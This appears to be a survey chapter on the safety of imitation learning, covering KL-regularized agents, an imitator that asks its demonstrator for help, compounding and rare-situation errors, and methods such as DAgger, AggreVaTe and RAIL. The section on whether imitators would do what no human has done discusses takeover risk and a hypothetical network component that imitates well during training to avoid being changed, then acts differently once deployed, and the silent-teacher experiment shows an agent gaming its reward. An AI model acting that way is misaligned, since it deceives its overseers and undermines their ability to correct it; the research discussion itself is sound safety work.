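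A careful predictor may have good reason to leave such acts possible. In an unfamiliar situation, it doesn't have enough information to rule out everything the human would never do, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They studied agents trained to earn rewards under a KL limit that keeps them close to such a predictor, called the base. If the human never takes some action that the base and the agent both occasionally take, the agent's KL divergence from the human is infinite, even when the human and the agent each have an arbitrarily small divergence from the base.

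Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested this with Mixtral as the base language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a sentiment classifier set its reward by scoring how positive the student's replies were. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of the 20 nats at the start to make silence likely. After that, Mixtral already assigned high probability to continued silence because it was a simple pattern, so staying silent used few additional nats. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward silence less reliably. That limit corresponds roughly to behavior that occurs in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000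 real conversations would include a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you."

A silent teacher is a mild failure, but the same thing could happen with a harmful act to which the base assigns low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that, with an idealized predictor as the base, an agent can pursue nearly the highest possible reward after something simple and unprecedented happens, while keeping its total KL from the base small. Their upper bound on this KL does not depend directly on how much human behavior the predictor was trained on. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and this happens extremely slowly. Real predictors only approximate the idealized one, so the theorem shows a risk but doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

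Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse, even if the base copied the human perfectly. An agent allowed a distance of 0.01 could move one percentage point of probability onto whichever action has the highest reward, even if the human never takes that action. A finite KL limit at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

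An imitator could request help instead of leaving a small probability on every act it can't rule out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such an imitator and proved guarantees for it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. At each step, the imitator ranks the candidates by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any selected candidate gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

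Suppose a car has two leading candidates. One gives braking a probability of 90% and continuing 10%, and the other gives them 70% and 30%. The car then brakes 70% of the time, continues 10% of the time, and asks the human the other 20% of the time. When the candidates agree completely, it never asks.

If the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. Let θ be the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help. Counting the choices the demonstrator makes when asked, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as when the demonstrator acts alone, so an action the demonstrator would never take has no chance of occurring. At each decision, this factor is between one and two, and it approaches one as the imitator asks less often.

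Two theorems make this more than a restatement of the assumption. If w is the true model's initial weight, it stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The imitator also asks less and less often:

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of available actions. The total number of questions can still be infinite, but they become rarer.

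Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the agent decides at random whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star, using probabilities that suit the client. A client quits if the recommendations clearly follow the wrong probabilities. The imitator considered about half a million candidate models, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations.

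The theoretical limit is far looser. If the candidates start with equal weights, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the sum of cubed probabilities, though that sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The theorem therefore shows that the questions eventually become rare, but doesn't give a useful estimate of how many there will be. With the same settings, the chance that the true model drops out of the leading candidates is only about five in a billion.

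Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved a limit on the imitator's probability of causing an event that is very unlikely, but not impossible, under the demonstrator. As the demonstrator's probability falls toward zero, so does the limit, but extremely slowly. In the restaurant example, the limit would drop below 100% only for events that the demonstrator causes with a probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). In practice, the guarantee covers acts that the demonstrator would never take, but does little to rule out ordinary rare accidents.

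All of these results require the true demonstrator to be one of the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. Engineers also have to set α well below the true model's initial weight without knowing that weight. The results on rare events also require the world to respond the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. In return, the method works in environments that never restart, whereas most earlier theory allowed a learner to begin again after each episode.

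A demonstrator also has to be available whenever the imitator queries. That may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations, but a car approaching a child can't wait for a person to respond. The imitator also ignores stakes when deciding whether to query, so it is as likely to query about a few centimeters of lane position as about braking if its candidates disagree by the same amount.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using this kind of imitator as the base for later training. Because it never gives an action more probability than the human would, any KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the human. But the exact method takes too much computation to run, and they had no practical version to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a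 strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Would a good imitator do what no human has done?

Cohen and Hutter make a simpler argument about the most extreme harm. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would be imitating humans extremely poorly. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so they are unlikely to do this.

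The bounds partly support this argument. If the demonstrators never do something, an imitator with a forward KL of ε over some period does it with probability at most 1 − e^(−ε), slightly less than ε when ε is small. An imitator within 0.0001 nats of human behavior each day has at most a 0.01% chance of attempting a takeover on any one day. Over ten years, the divergences add up to about 0.37 nats, and the limit rises to about 31%. So even a very good imitation score isn't enough to show that a takeover attempt is sufficiently unlikely.

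But 31% is an upper limit, reached only if the imitator's entire mismatch with human behavior went toward taking control. Ordinary prediction errors are scattered, while a takeover would require a long series of competent, coordinated actions. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether something could steer the errors toward a takeover. Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that something would do so.

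David Krueger made one of these arguments in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). A flexible model trained on human decisions should learn something like human planning, but probably not exactly. For example, it might learn to plan without human time limits, which could be dangerous. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and noted that the errors might be relatively harmless. Cohen and Hutter respond that an AI able to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning, since even very thorough human effort looks nothing like a takeover. This is persuasive where the recordings contain decisions on which the two kinds of planner would differ, but planners that behave identically in every recorded situation get the same log loss.

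Cohen and Hutter also consider an argument adapted from work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which the network contains a goal-directed component. The component lets the network imitate well during training so that training won't change it, then acts differently once people are using the system. No bound based on training data could rule this out, because the mismatch during training could be zero. They answer that the component would do nothing during training except approve the imitation, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They call this answer "not a knockdown argument," partly because it depends on the design of the network.

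Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is compatible with the silent teacher experiment, where simple inhuman behavior was fairly unlikely when Mixtral produced text by itself but became common when an agent searched for reward. They defend only systems that imitate, and they consider reinforcement learning agents with long-term plans much more dangerous.

The argument also depends on the harm being something that people never cause, and human drivers do sometimes fail to brake for a child.

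## Why severe errors gather in rare situations

Even when an imitator's total mismatch with the demonstrator is limited, its errors can be concentrated in a few situations. Where they occur depends partly on the recordings it learns from. Recordings of a skilled driver, for example, contain few dangerous situations because the driver avoids them, so the imitator has few examples to copy in the situations where a mistake would do the most damage. Its own mistakes can also take it into those situations more often than the driver got into them.

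### What the recordings leave out

Suppose a situation arises in a fraction p of the demonstrator's drives, and developers record N drives. The chance that no recording contains it is (1 − p)^N. Now take an imitator that copies the demonstrator perfectly in every situation it has seen and guesses in all others. If it meets the situation as often as the demonstrator does, the chance that a new drive brings up the situation and the imitator has to guess is

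p × (1 − p)^N

This value is tiny for common situations, because the recordings almost certainly contain them, and for extremely rare ones, because they hardly ever come up. It peaks at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is about 0.37/N. The table shows the pattern for 100,000 recorded drives.

| How often the situation arises | Chance that the recordings lack it | Guesses per billion new drives |
|---|---|---|
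| 1 in 10,000 drives | 0.005% | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 drives | 37% | 3,679 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 drives | 90% | 905 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 drives | 99% | 99 |

One kind of rare situation may cause only a few thousand guesses in a billion drives, but there are many kinds. If 10,000 of them each arise once in 100,000 drives, the imitator will have to guess about once every 27 drives. Recording ten times as many drives would nearly eliminate guesses in these situations, but guesses would then be most frequent in situations that arise once in a million drives.

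The formula has no term for harm. A street parade and a skid on ice may be equally rare, but only the skid is dangerous. Dangerous situations become rare in the recordings when the demonstrator is skilled enough to avoid them. Suppose a careless driver skids once in 1,000 drives and a careful driver once in a million. In 100,000 recorded drives, the careless driver provides about 100 skids from which a model could learn to recover, while the careful driver has a 90% chance of providing none.

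An imitator may also skid more often than the driver it copies. If it skids in a fraction q of its drives, the chance of an unfamiliar skid is q × (1 − p)^N, which keeps rising as the demonstrator's rate p falls. If an imitator of the careful driver corners slightly too fast and skids once in 1,000 drives, it would have about 905,000 unfamiliar skids per billion drives instead of 905.

The training objective does not determine what a policy does in an unfamiliar situation. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that when the demonstrator is deterministic, every policy that copies the recorded actions has the same likelihood, whatever it does in situations that were not recorded. Two such policies have equal log loss even if one brakes for an unrecorded hazard and the other accelerates toward it.

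The calculation is too pessimistic in treating every situation as unrelated to the others. A network trained on thousands of encounters with pedestrians will probably brake for one in an unfamiliar coat. The calculation is also too optimistic, because a network is unlikely to learn how to handle skids from a single recorded example.

### One mistake leads to another

Four years before their cliff example, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's extra cost can grow with the square of the length of an episode. Let ε be the chance that the imitator disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator at a given step, averaged over the situations the demonstrator gets into. If an episode has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

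imitator's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

Rajaraman and colleagues give an informal derivation. If the imitator errs with probability ε at every step of a T-step episode, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, it never recovers and incurs the maximum loss at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, it then loses about 48 steps per episode on average, whereas an imitator that recovered immediately from each error would lose only 0.1. Doubling the episode to 2,000 steps raises the average loss to about 187 steps, nearly four times as many. The upper limit for 1,000 steps is 100, about twice the average of 48, because the errors could all come at the start.

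Quadratic growth is compatible with the limit from Foster and colleagues, which is proportional to the largest possible cost of a whole episode multiplied by the mismatch over that episode. Here the largest cost is T, and the mismatch is about Tε if the error rate per step stays the same, so the limit also grows with T².

The quadratic limit is also tight, according to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger. One example it cites, by Kääriäinen, is a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The model might err only 0.01% of the time when it receives the correct previous item, but it can make about 47 mistakes in 1,000 items when it has to use its own last output instead.

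Rajaraman and colleagues object to another example, Ross and Bagnell's imitator that disagrees with the demonstrator at rate ε and loses about T²ε. Ordinary behavior cloning would learn that task perfectly from a single recorded episode. The example therefore shows how badly a policy with a given error rate can perform, but not that training would produce such a policy.

DAgger trains on situations the imitator has reached, so ε can refer to those instead. The guarantee is then

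imitator's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + u × T × ε

where u is the most that one disagreement can add to the cost-to-go if the demonstrator makes every later decision. To prove this, Ross and colleagues consider an episode in which the imitator controls the first t steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Giving the imitator one more step changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up all T of these changes gives the limit.

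When the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small. If drifting toward the edge of the lane takes five steps to correct, u is 5, and the extra cost in the example above is at most 0.5 per episode. Even an expert can't recover from the same mistake at the edge of a cliff, so u is close to T and the limit is back at 100, no better than for behavior cloning.

Because u is a maximum, the limit is the same wherever the disagreements happen. Suppose one in every 1,000 steps is critical, like the moment when a robot arm lines up with a cube. A mistake at a critical step loses 100 steps, and a mistake anywhere else loses 1. Two imitators each disagree with the demonstrator on 0.01% of steps. If one spreads its disagreements evenly, it loses about 0.11 steps per 1,000-step episode. If all of the other's disagreements come at critical steps, it is wrong at 10% of those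 steps and loses 10 steps per episode. DAgger counts disagreements, so it gives both imitators the same score.

More rounds of DAgger don't necessarily remove the remaining disagreements with the demonstrator. In the guarantee, ε is roughly the error rate of the best policy the learner can represent, measured over all the situations reached during training. If no such policy can copy the demonstrator in all of those situations, ε stays above zero.

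### The limits of any method

Rajaraman and colleagues also asked how much of this problem a better method could avoid. They constructed a task with M situations, one of which is a dead end. In every other situation, one action is correct. It earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new situation drawn at random. Any other action leads to the dead end, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The demonstrator always takes the correct action. Most draws produce the same common situation, and each rare one has a probability of 1/(N + 1), the value of p that maximizes p × (1 − p)^N.

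Any method that learns from N recorded episodes has, on some task of this kind, an expected loss of at least a constant times MT²/N, up to a maximum proportional to T, where M is the number of rare situations and T is the number of steps per episode. Suppose there are 100,000 recordings, 1,000 steps per episode, ten rare situations and two possible actions. The correct action can change from one step to the next, so the learner needs separate examples for each step. At each step, it has a 0.0037% chance of meeting a situation it has no example for, and half of its guesses are wrong. These wrong guesses lead it to the dead end in about 1.8% of episodes, and it loses about nine steps per episode on average.

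*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) explains that a method that uses only recordings lacks information about which action the demonstrator would take in an unvisited situation and what each action would do there. Behavior cloning comes within a constant factor of the theoretical limit when the demonstrator is deterministic. In these worst cases, then, the loss is due to missing information, and using the same recordings more cleverly would not remove it.

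Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies even if the learner practices for N episodes and can ask the demonstrator for the correct action in every situation it reaches. If the learner takes a wrong action, it spends the rest of the episode at the dead end, where the demonstrator's answers are useless. It learns the most by following the demonstrator throughout, which gives it the same information as a recording. This is consistent with the DAgger guarantee, because a mistake in this task is irreversible and u is close to T.

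Knowing what the actions do helps more. Rajaraman and colleagues designed MIMIC-MD for a learner that has an exact model of its environment. They proved an upper limit on the method's loss that grows with T^(3/2) instead of T². For T = 1,000 steps, that makes the limit about 32 times smaller, ignoring constants. The method divides the recordings in half and copies the demonstrator in every situation that appears in the first half. In other situations, it uses the model to choose actions that make its later behavior resemble the second half as closely as possible. An imitator in an unfamiliar situation can therefore look for a way back to familiar ones.

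Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that methods that only match overall frequencies miss this improved rate because these methods may choose a different action even where the recordings show what the demonstrator did.

The lower limit describes the hardest task for a given number of recordings, N, and the rare situations in that task become rarer as N grows. On real roads, how often a situation occurs doesn't depend on N. For a fixed set of situations, the chance of a missing example falls quickly once N is well above 1/p. The theorem also caps the reward at 1 per step, so an error is severe only if its effects last. The theorem doesn't cover a single step with a loss of a million.

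### Small errors that grow

These results count disagreements, which works for a choice between braking and continuing but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that an imitator can learn a smooth function very accurately and still have no chance of matching it exactly at a new point. The imitator then disagrees 100% of the time, which makes bounds like T²ε useless. How well it performs depends instead on whether its small errors fade or grow.

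Simchowitz and colleagues showed that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially with or without the demonstrator in control. In their setting, the demonstrator is deterministic and its actions change smoothly with the situation. For any method that produces a similarly smooth policy, there is a task on which the imitator's error is larger than the error achievable on the demonstrator's own situations by a factor of at least a constant times 1.05^T, where T is the number of steps, until the error reaches a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The 1.05^T term is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

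The proof uses two machines that respond differently to being pushed sideways. Each has its own demonstrator, who knows how to correct the displacement on that machine. The relevant recordings contain no sideways displacement and look identical for both machines, so they don't show which one the imitator is controlling. The imitator also has to copy a complicated function elsewhere in the task, and its small errors there push the machine sideways.

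Let a be the strength of the imitator's response to a displacement. With one choice of constants, an imitator that otherwise copies the recorded actions multiplies the displacement at each step by

1.2 + a on one machine, and a − 0.95 on the other

The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes the two factors 1.075 and −1.075. The displacement then grows about 37-fold in 50 steps on either machine, and any other choice of a makes it grow faster on one of them. The machines would settle if left alone, but doing nothing would mean departing from the recorded actions.

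Giving the imitator the true cost function wouldn't solve this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the result also applies to methods that are given the costs, as long as they learn only from the recordings. Even if the imitator has the exact cost of a large displacement, the recordings may not show which action would reduce it. Missing costs therefore only partly explain severe errors in unfamiliar situations.

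In simulations of this task, behavior cloning's error while acting increased during training, even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than any learned policy, because the machine is stable without control. Learned policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided exponential growth in error. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, also did better than ordinary cloning.

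The theorem covers policies whose randomness is the same in every situation. For a broader class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a weaker result, using a performance measure that weights the worst outcomes more heavily. In that case, the large errors are very unlikely. More flexible randomness can therefore make runaway errors rarer without eliminating them, and a test on a modest number of episodes could miss them.

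The learner can also avoid the problem if it knows how the machine responds to its actions, or if the demonstrations are varied enough. A demonstrator whose actions include some random noise may produce small displacements and then correct them, which gives the imitator corrections to copy. With such demonstrations, ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential growth in error under additional smoothness and stability conditions. But if the machine can be unstable when left alone, no policy learned only from recordings avoids this growth on some tasks.

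### Learners that cannot copy the demonstrator

More varied recordings might teach a car to recover from a skid, but they can't strengthen its brakes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies misspecified learners like this one, such as a self-driving car that can't recognize hand gestures at an intersection, or a robot that has to insert a peg without the sense of touch a person would use.

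They argue that a learner that can't avoid every mistake must interact with its environment to find out which ones are especially severe. Recordings of the human's late, firm stops don't show what would happen in a car with weaker brakes. Practice in a simulator would show that some attempts end slightly past the line and others in the middle of a crossing.

In principle, a learner that knows the consequences of its actions can find a good substitute for the demonstrator's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that compares every pair of candidate policies. Given enough recordings, the shortfall of the policy it picks is at most proportional to the mismatch between the demonstrator's policy and the closest candidate. But a million candidates would require about 500 billion comparisons, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

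No method can always find a good policy quickly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result by Jia and colleagues (2024) about tasks with T steps, two actions per step and up to 2^T candidate policies. To get close to the best policy, a learner may need about as many queries as there are candidates, which is more than a billion when T is 30. This is true even if the learner can ask for the demonstrator's exact cost-to-go after any action. Knowing how serious a mistake would be for the demonstrator doesn't necessarily tell a learner with different abilities which policy is best for it.

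Efficient learning therefore requires some structure in the task. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a condition on how much the learner can improve its current policy in the demonstrator's situations. It compares the improvement from the best available policy with the improvement the learner could make if it could choose any action. If the gap is at most δ for every policy and reward function under consideration, the reward lost to misspecification is at most Tδ, where T is the length of the episode. This limit grows in proportion to T instead of T². For the car with weak brakes, δ could be small if braking a little earlier is almost as good as stopping late, but it would be large if safety often depended on a stop the car can't make.

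The learner also needs to practice in the right situations. Starting practice episodes from points in the demonstrator's recordings can save time, but some of those points may not suit the learner. For example, a recording might include a moment when the human is 20 meters from a red light and still traveling at 50 kilometers per hour. A learner whose car has weak brakes gains little by practicing from there, since it should never get into that position. It needs to practice braking early, which the recordings don't show.

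Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest also starting the learner in situations drawn from a less skilled policy that the learner can carry out. In their simulated tasks, this worked better than starting only from the demonstrator's situations. Their guarantee, like others against the worst cost function, gives severe errors no priority unless developers rule out cost functions that treat a slip as seriously as a crash.

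### Measuring the worst episodes

Santara and colleagues tested whether GAIL's worst episodes are worse than the demonstrator's, using CVaR. At the 90% level, CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Its general formula for an episode cost Z is

CVaR_α(Z) = minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

where α is 0.9 for the worst tenth, and the best ν is the cost that separates those episodes from the rest. Suppose that 95 of 100 drives cost 1 and the other five cost 100. The average is 5.95. The worst ten drives include all five expensive ones and five of the others, so CVaR is 50.5.

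The demonstrators in these experiments were trained policies, not people. Each simulated task had a true cost function, hidden from the imitators, that Santara and colleagues could use to check the results afterwards. The table gives the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Lower is better, and most values are negative because the robots earn rewards for moving forward.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
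|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL's worst episodes were worse than the demonstrator's on four tasks and better on Walker. RAIL, the method that Santara and colleagues proposed, improved on GAIL in all five. But each figure is an average of only about five episodes, the worst of 50. On Humanoid, about 90% of the demonstrator's episodes had a cost of −9,840 or lower. Replacing one of these with an early fall could raise the average of the worst five by almost 2,000. Two or three more falls could therefore explain the whole gap between GAIL and the demonstrator, and RAIL's apparent advantage of 49 over the demonstrator is far too small to show a real difference.

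RAIL adds a second term to GAIL's objective, equal to a constant times the CVaR of the penalties from GAIL's classifier. During training, the learner runs a batch of episodes and adds up the penalties in each one. The tenth of episodes with the worst totals then have extra influence on the next policy update. The classifier also trains on this term, so it learns to assign penalties that make the learner's worst episodes look as bad as possible.

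As in GAIL, these penalties don't necessarily reflect real harm. Suppose a car leaves its turn signal on for 200 steps, which the human almost never does. With Ho and Ermon's version of the penalty and an ideal classifier, this would raise the total by at most about 139 compared with perfectly matched behavior. Running a red light for five steps would raise it by at most 3.5. RAIL would then do more to correct the turn signal. It probably worked on the walking robots because a fall looks very different from walking and also loses much of the reward.

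*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* aims for the lowest average cost with a CVaR no worse than the demonstrator's. Since the true costs are unknown, it compares the learner and the demonstrator under cost functions learned during training. RAIL instead compares the learner's worst episodes with the demonstrator's behavior as a whole. If the worst tenth of drives take place on ice, RAIL tries to make the learner's icy drives resemble the human's typical drive, whereas the risk-sensitive method compares them with the human's icy drives, which are also worse than usual.

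The paper also calculates how far the CVaRs of a learner and a demonstrator with similar average behavior can differ. If the two are within a Wasserstein distance of δ, their CVaRs can differ by at least δ divided by the fraction of episodes in the tail. For the worst tenth of episodes, that is ten times δ, because the whole mismatch can come from those episodes.

The same paper casts some doubt on Santara and colleagues' results. Its experiments used the same GAIL code but did not reproduce GAIL's poor performance in the worst episodes. The original tasks are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the policy. The paper also identifies a likely error in one of RAIL's gradient formulas and corrects it in its implementation.

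A more demanding test added noise to the actions in two simple control tasks and to the costs in Hopper and Walker. The table shows the average cost of the worst 30% of episodes (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
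| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

GAIL's worst episodes were worse than the demonstrator's on all four tasks. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison because each training run included 30,000 test episodes. Risk-sensitive GAIL clearly improved on GAIL in CartPole and Walker, but the intervals overlap in the other two tasks. It clearly improved on RAIL only in CartPole. The advantage was more consistent when the comparison used only the ten best policies from the end of each run, but choosing those policies required the true costs, which an imitator doesn't have.

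Methods that target the worst episodes also need more data, because only those episodes provide direct information about the tail. The risk-sensitive experiments used 100 recorded episodes and generated another 100 in each round of training. That is enough to study the worst 30% of episodes, but not a disaster that happens once in a million drives. If such a disaster cost 1,000,000, it would add 1 to the average cost and 10 to the CVaR of the worst tenth. But only about one in 10,000 batches of 100 drives would contain it, so nearly every update would be computed as if the disaster never happened.

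## Weighting each error by its later consequences

A method that relies on observing the worst episodes learns little about rare disasters. Another approach estimates how much worse an individual mistake makes everything that follows. Entering a bend too fast can then carry a large penalty even if the drive ends well.

### How separate errors add up to extra cost

The DAgger guarantee came from handing the imitator one more step of the drive at a time, with each handover adding at most u to the expected cost. Keeping the actual change at each step, instead of replacing it with the maximum, gives an exact result:

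J(π) − J(π*) = Σ E_learner[Q*(s, π(s)) − V*(s)]

J(π) is the learner's expected total cost, and J(π*) is the demonstrator's. Q*(s, a) is the cost-to-go of action a if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, and V*(s) is the cost-to-go if the demonstrator also chooses the current action. The sum runs over every step, and E_learner averages over the situations the learner gets into. Ross and Bagnell prove this equation, called the performance difference lemma. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002).

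The term in brackets is the penalty each error should have. In the earlier cliff road example, if every step at the bottom carries a penalty of 1, driving off at the first of 1,000 decisions adds 1,000 to the total. The later actions add zero, because by then the demonstrator could do no better. Staying on the road but disagreeing with the demonstrator 50 times, with an extra penalty of perhaps 0.2 each time, adds only 10.

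The lemma also works with the roles swapped:

J(π) − J(π*) = Σ E_demonstrator[Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, π*(s))]

Q^π is the cost-to-go if the learner makes all the later decisions. The situations for this version can all come from the demonstrator's recorded drives, but it requires knowing how the learner would cope after each action. The first version needs situations that the learner reached and a demonstrator who can take over. Both versions require finding out what happens after a mistake, which an ordinary recording doesn't include.

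### A demonstrator that can recalculate

The later consequences of an error are easiest to determine when the demonstrator is a computer program. In model predictive control, a program plans its next several moves by minimizing an explicit objective function, makes the first move, and plans again. Planning this often can be too slow for a small onboard computer, so engineers train a network to imitate the program.

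In *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss*, Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual squared error with the objective that the program minimizes. They fix the first move to the network's choice, let the program plan the rest as well as it can, and use the objective's resulting value as the loss. They tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a rod, with a plan of 20 moves covering one second. Networks trained this way broke the limits on position and speed much less often than cloned ones, with similar or lower values of the objective. The drawback is that training requires solving a new planning problem for every action the network tries, though a simpler approximation of the plan reduced the training time.

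Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, apply the same idea to steering and work out how it relates to squared error. For a small steering error e,

extra cost ≈ ½ × h(s) × e²

where h(s) measures how sharply the cost-to-go rises on either side of the best steering angle. The correct loss is therefore squared error with a weight for each situation. In the simplest case, with a linear model of the car, quadratic costs and no limits in play, h is the same everywhere, and plain squared error already ranks steering errors correctly. The weight can change once the car runs up against a limit, for example on how far or how fast it can steer.

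### Letting the demonstrator finish the drive

A human driver has no cost function to solve again, but can take the wheel. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, AggreVaTe (short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate"), uses this to measure cost-to-go directly. Each round has four steps:

1. Start a new drive, pick a random step t, and let the current policy drive until then.
2. At step t, try some action, which can be chosen at random.
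3. Give the demonstrator control for the rest of the drive, and record the total cost from step t onward.
4. After many such drives, add the records to those from earlier rounds, and train a new policy to choose actions with a low recorded cost.

In the first round, the demonstrator also drives the part before step t. After the last round, the engineers keep whichever policy did best in a separate test.

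The fourth step is cost-sensitive learning with costs-to-go as the entries in the table. Each drive fills in only one entry, the cost-to-go of the action the car tried. One simple way to fill in the missing entries is to train a network to predict the cost-to-go of any action in any situation. The policy then takes the action with the lowest predicted cost-to-go.

With unlimited data in each round, Ross and Bagnell prove that

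J(best policy) ≤ J(π*) + T × (ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that vanishes after many rounds

T is the number of steps. ε_class is the cost-to-go that the best available policy adds per step, compared with the best actions, across all the situations collected during training. ε_regret measures how far the policies from successive rounds fall short of that best single policy, and suitable training methods bring it to zero.

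DAgger's guarantee has the same form, but it assumes that every disagreement does as much harm as the worst possible one. If two imitators disagree with the demonstrator equally often, AggreVaTe's training favors the one that doesn't disagree at critical steps, while DAgger's treats them alike.

The guarantee weakens when a network has to predict the costs. With two actions and 1,000 steps, it still allows an extra cost of up to about 280 steps when the predictions miss the best possible ones by about 0.1 steps.

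AggreVaTe also collects data slowly. It gets one record from a whole drive, whereas DAgger would get 1,000 from a drive of 1,000 steps. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. Even then, AggreVaTe is hard to use on real roads, because learning the consequences of failing to brake for a child would mean trying it. The method is therefore limited to simulators, or to mistakes whose consequences the demonstrator can estimate without a crash.

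### A road only the demonstrator can drive

AggreVaTe measures how well the demonstrator would recover from a mistake, but the learner may recover much less well. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver choosing between a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safer road to the same destination. The demonstrator drives the narrow road easily, but no policy available to the learner can stay on it. Some of the learner's policies can drive the longer road.

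Suppose the demonstrator incurs a cost of 10 on the narrow road and 20 on the longer road, and falling has a cost of 1,000. At the fork, AggreVaTe records a cost-to-go of 10 for the narrow road and 20 for the longer one, because the demonstrator never falls. The learner picks the narrow road and falls. The guarantee still holds, but ε_class is now too large for the guarantee to be useful.

The lemma handles this case correctly because it averages over the situations the learner gets into, so it counts every error the learner makes on the narrow road. AggreVaTe treats the collected situations as fixed while it trains the next policy, so its training objective doesn't include the mistakes the learner will make after choosing the narrow road.

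Cheng and Boots found that the same blind spot can make the policies worse from round to round. In their two-step example, a policy is a single number x, which it must use as its action at both steps. The first action moves the system to position 10x, and the cost is the squared distance between that position and the second action. The best choice is x = 0, which has zero cost. But the demonstrator always matches the position at the second step, so every first action appears to have zero cost. If AggreVaTe starts at x = 1, its next three policies are x = 10, 55 and 220, and the cost rises from 81 to about 3.9 million.

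The guarantee still holds here because it covers only the best policy in the sequence, which is the first. Engineers often use the last policy instead, because finding the best one takes more test drives. Cheng and Boots show that the sequence settles down if each policy has a weak enough effect on the situations that follow, and that regularization can stabilize it when the effect is stronger.

Ross and Bagnell's own alternative reverses the order, so the demonstrator drives to the random step, and the learner then tries an action and finishes the drive. At the fork, the narrow road now gets a cost of about 1,000 because the learner falls off it. This version finds a policy about as good as any available policy that usually encounters situations like those where practice starts. However, if the demonstrator always takes the narrow road, practice never starts on the longer one, and the learner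 may not learn to drive it.

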